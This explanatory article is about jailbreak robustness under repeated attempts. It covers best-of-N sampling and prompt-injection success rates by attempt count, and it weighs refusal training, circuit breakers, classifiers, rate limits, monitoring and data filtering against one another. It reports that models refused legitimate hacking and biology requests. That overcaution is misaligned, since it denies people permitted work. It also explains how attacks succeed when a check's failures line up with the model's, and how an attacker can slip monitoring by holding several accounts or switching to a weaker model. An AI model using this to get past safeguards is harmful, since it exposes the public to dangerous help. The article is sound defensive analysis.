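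Much of the decision to refuse shows up in the first words of an answer. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured Llama 3.2 3B's tendency to refuse by the probability that it would open with "I can't". Across 11,000 prompts, this measure accounted for about 88% of the refusals. It was less reliable for individual prompts, scoring a refused prompt higher than an answered one about 76% of the time.

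Biroli's linear predictor uses the network's internal state from even earlier, before the network has written anything. On Qwen2.5 3B, it explained none of the variation in success between perturbations at the input layer, 24% by the fourth layer and 67% by the thirty-first of 36. A run with more answers per prompt gave the 69% in his main results. The success rate therefore depends on what the network computes from the spelling rather than on the spelling itself. The predictor explained 76% of the variation on Llama 3.1 8B. Its poor result on Gemma 2 9B came partly from noise, since no predictor could have explained more than about 44% there.

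He also tested whether the predicted quantity causes the outcome. Adjusting perturbations to move the predictor's reading by about one standard deviation raised the share of flagged answers from 5.6% to 16.4% in one direction and lowered it to 2.2% in the other. Larger adjustments in random directions left the share at about 6%. With HarmBench's labels, the rates were roughly ten times lower but changed in the same directions.

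### A rate for each input

The experiments support treating a model's disposition to refuse as a function that assigns a rate of harmful answers to every input, rather than the all-or-nothing trait that everyday speech suggests. The rate may be 0.01% for one wording of a request and 40% for another. The model "refuses the request" only in the sense that the rate is low for the wordings people normally use.

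The rate also depends on the decoder and on what counts as harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, defines each prompt's refusal probability as the sum of the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. This is the same kind of per-input rate, but it leaves out refusals phrased differently, so one minus this probability isn't the chance of a harmful answer.

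A small experiment can show where a given model lies between the low-probability and hard-constraint readings. A tester draws 10,000 random perturbations of one request and samples two answers to each. If 1% of answers are harmful, the number of perturbations with two harmful answers depends on how q, the probability of a harmful answer, varies across perturbations.

| How q varies between perturbations | Perturbations with two harmful answers, out of 10,000 |
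|---|---|
| Every perturbation has q = 1% | about 1 |
| Repeat rate of 30%, as on the 2024 models | about 30 |
| 1% of perturbations always succeed, the rest never | about 100 |

Two answers are enough because the chance that both are harmful is the average of q², where q is the chance that one answer is harmful, and this average differs between the two readings. The tester should leave truncation off because it could rule out answers to which the model gives a nonzero probability.

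The judge can also create apparent gaps in the refusal if it wrongly flags both answers to the same odd prompt. In Biroli's data, about 1% of perturbations put the network into an abnormal internal state. Granite Guardian flagged 65% of the answers from that state, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.4%. With Granite Guardian alone, those perturbations would look like real gaps, so a person should read the pairs in which both answers are judged harmful.

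A tester can't use paired samples to distinguish a rate of zero from one too small to observe. That requires the model's token probabilities. The probability of any one harmful answer is a lower limit on the rate for that prompt, and without truncation it is always above zero. Estimating the total probability of harmful answers is much harder, and the methods tested by Wu and Hilton, and by Parulekar and Liu, cover only a single output token in very small models.

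## Which safeguards still hold after many attempts?

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer depends on the chance per draw, p, and the number of draws, N. Developers can lower p, add a second check after the model, limit N, or train the model without the knowledge required for a harmful answer.

### Making each draw less likely to succeed

Dividing p by ten multiplies the mean number of draws needed for a success by ten. The effect on a whole test set depends on N. In the earlier Beta example, training that divided every request's rate by ten would lower the success rate from 9.1% to 0.9% with one draw per request, but only from 96% to 89% with 10,000 draws.

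Developers lower p partly by finding requests that get past the refusal and training the model on them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so it could fix their weaknesses before release. OpenAI says its latest models have already saturated the common robustness tests. A saturated test can't distinguish a per-draw rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, even though the difference is large over 10,000 draws.

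Stronger refusal training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Circuit breakers act on a network's internal activations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says the training aims to preserve the activations for harmless text and push those for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one, which is meant to scramble the model's processing of that text. Hughes and colleagues reached attack success rates of 52% on Llama with circuit breakers and 94% without, but the difference isn't a clean measure of the benefit because the protected model is a version of Llama 3 and the ordinary one is Llama 3.1. They also reached 67% on Cygnet, a commercial system from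 the security firm Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defenses.

A model can also reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning time of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and measured how often attacks succeeded. Some tasks had an unambiguous rule, such as to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore planted text that tried to make the model answer 42. On many of these, the success rate fell toward zero as reasoning time grew, although the researchers hadn't trained the models against the attacks.

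For requests for harmful help, however, an attacking program often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking a rule, and more reasoning didn't lower the attack's success rate in those cases. Human graders often disagreed about the same answers. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule it knows, but can't settle what an unclear rule means.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model and on whether the attacker can see the reasoning. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models benefit too, as long as their reasoning stays hidden. When an attacker could read the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. One likely cause is that longer visible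 reasoning has more places where harmful content can appear.

### Adding a second check

Many providers run a separate classifier that screens the request, the answer or both and blocks whatever it flags as harmful. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p and the classifier misses a fraction q of harmful answers, they reach the user at a rate of p × q. With p = q = 1%, the rate is 0.01%, and the average number of draws needed to get a harmful answer rises from 100 to 10,000. The chance of getting at least one within 100 draws falls from 63% to 1%.

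The multiplication works only if q is the fraction of this model's harmful answers to these prompts that the check misses. A check might miss 1% of ordinary harmful answers but 30% of those that follow a strangely worded prompt, because the wording that led the model to answer also makes the check less accurate. The combined rate would then be 0.3%, and a harmful answer would get past the check after about 333 draws on average.

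How the check's mistakes are spread over draws and requests also matters. The table gives the expected share of requests with at least one success if p is 1% for every request and the check has a 1% error rate.

| When the check fails | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with a new 1% chance on every draw | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Always on the same 1% of requests | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% | 1% |
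| On exactly the draws where the model complies | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The checks in the first two rows give the same result in a test with one draw per request. With a million draws per request, the first protects almost no requests, while the second still protects 99% of them.

A check behaves as in the first row if its verdict is randomly sampled. This happens when the model judges the request in the same output as its answer, because every new draw repeats the judgment. A separate classifier that runs without randomness gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so repeating an identical exchange doesn't help the attacker. Its verdict can still change between attempts in practice, since a new perturbation or a new answer gives it new text to judge.

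In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on one open model, using 100 draws for each of 100 test behaviors. A defense that stopped 99.8% of single draws failed at least once on 12 behaviors, while one that stopped 95.6% failed at least once on 10. The second defense let through about 22 times as many draws, but they were concentrated on those 10 behaviors, with an average of about 44 successes each. The first defense's failures averaged about two for each of its 12 behaviors.

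### Classifiers in use

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for deployed classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote plain-language rules for permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate training examples from the rules, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the output partway through.

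Researchers tested a prototype safeguard in a bug-bounty program with 405 participants and prizes of up to $15,000. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a more practical one. The new version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

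Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts got past the model, and with them, less than 5% did. This suggests that q, the share of unrefused attempts that the classifiers let through, is less than about 6%. If the classifiers' errors were random on each draw, the mean number of attempts needed for a success would be at least 17 times as high. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests.

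*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both costs. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions, and the last column gives compute relative to the first system.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
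| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe is a simple linear classifier that reads the protected model's own activations, so it takes almost no extra compute to run. The probe and an external classifier had less overlap in their mistakes than two external classifiers did, and they also worked better in combination. This comparison measures how independent the checks are of each other, but not how independent their mistakes are of the model's own failures to refuse. The formula p × q assumes that second kind of independence.

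The ranking of the four systems is uncertain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last system were no better than the first, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Each system also protected a different model or faced a different set of testers. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks against the third system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

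These tests also define failure strictly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions in a row, so they count only methods that work on most of them. Best-of-N gets one answer at a time. Participants in the first program did extract some harmful information.

A test of the whole system can hide the failure of one layer. SecureBio, an organization that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its separate classifiers before the model's release in November 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), all versions with the full production safeguards refused every request in a test about evading DNA-synthesis screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, but an updated version that OpenAI then supplied refused every request. Tests of the whole system alone would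 not have shown this difference, because the classifiers made up for the early version's failure to refuse.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It doesn't change the odds that any one attempt succeeds, but it makes repeated attempts take longer. At 100 attempts a day, a request with an effective rate of 1% takes one day on average to succeed, and one with a rate of 0.01% takes 100 days. The limit therefore works best when other safeguards have already made the effective rate small. It also has to leave room for heavy legitimate use, and it applies per account, so one person may get around it by holding several.

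Account monitoring uses the attempts themselves as evidence. Best-of-N produces a long series of refusals of the same request, which ordinary users rarely do. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a separate probability d of leading the provider to close the account. The attempts continue until one or the other happens, so the chance that success comes first is

p ÷ (p + d)

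With p = d = 1%, the chance is 50%. With p = 0.01% and d = 1%, it is about 1%, no matter how many attempts the person is willing to make. Without monitoring, the chance would approach 100% as N grows.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organization FAR.AI argues that people who want to misuse a model will probably try several. They may give up, attract enough attention for security staff to catch them, or find a model weak enough to break. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest and none on the two strongest. Monitoring by one provider does little if an attacker can move to a weaker model from another.

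Monitoring also puts suspicion on people whose harmless requests the model refuses. BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts by SecureBio's experts, includes harmless ones that a model should answer. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the share jumped to 57%. At 37%, a biologist asking similar questions would get three refusals in about five prompts. A provider that counted refusals without reading the refused prompts would flag many such users.

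### Removing the knowledge

A person who runs an open model on their own computer needs no account, faces no rate limit or external classifier, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training text.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. A keyword list picked out documents that might concern dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training text. The stricter filter removed all of them. A milder version, used for part of the data, passed them to a small classifier and removed only those it flagged as relevant. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

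The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about those subjects. Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps.

Filtering makes a correct answer less likely but doesn't make refusals more likely, so an evaluator that checks only whether the model complies might record a success on the first draw. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 details and the model has to guess each one from four options. A single draw gets them all right about once in a trillion times. Ten guesses at a single detail would include the right one 94% of the time, but the person would have to know which guess was right.

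The evidence on filtering comes from small models and harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model answered only half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would work on a model that knows far more. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breakers helped against this, but no defense in the study withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied documents.

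### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for repeated attempts, mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in something it reads, such as a web page. As in best-of-N, the attacker can try many times, but the model has to ignore an instruction rather than refuse a harmful request, so the success rates can differ.

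The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The figures for the two later models come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

| Model | Setting | 1 attempt | More attempts |
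|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A later prompt-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same later benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If every attack on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the success rate would be 38% after 10 attempts and over 99% after 100. The measured rate grew more slowly, as one would expect if some targets are much harder than others. On Opus 5, a constant 0.2% chance would give about 3% after 15 attempts, close to the measured 2.0%. Opus 5 is much harder to attack, but over those 15 attempts, each extra attempt still added nearly as much as a constant chance would predict.

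After 200 attempts, safeguards reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios.

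The newest figures for harmful requests come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models from many developers. In late 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% and 6.2%. For Astra on the chemical test, the success rate after 100 independent attempts could be anywhere from 1.4%, if a few attacks always worked and the rest never did, to 76%, if all attacks had the same chance. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

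Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 shows how uneven the chances of breaking a model are. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, yet 74% of participants never did. Some of them probably sent only a few messages, but the 1,179 who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found a working method kept using it.

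Developers report these numbers differently. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks. Google and Meta gave no figures for repeated attempts. Anthropic's figures came from a benchmark by Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Even the fuller reports stop at 100 or 200 attempts, while the 2024 experiments went to 10,000. They also describe a model on the day of its release. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and now reruns its biology test regularly to track changes.
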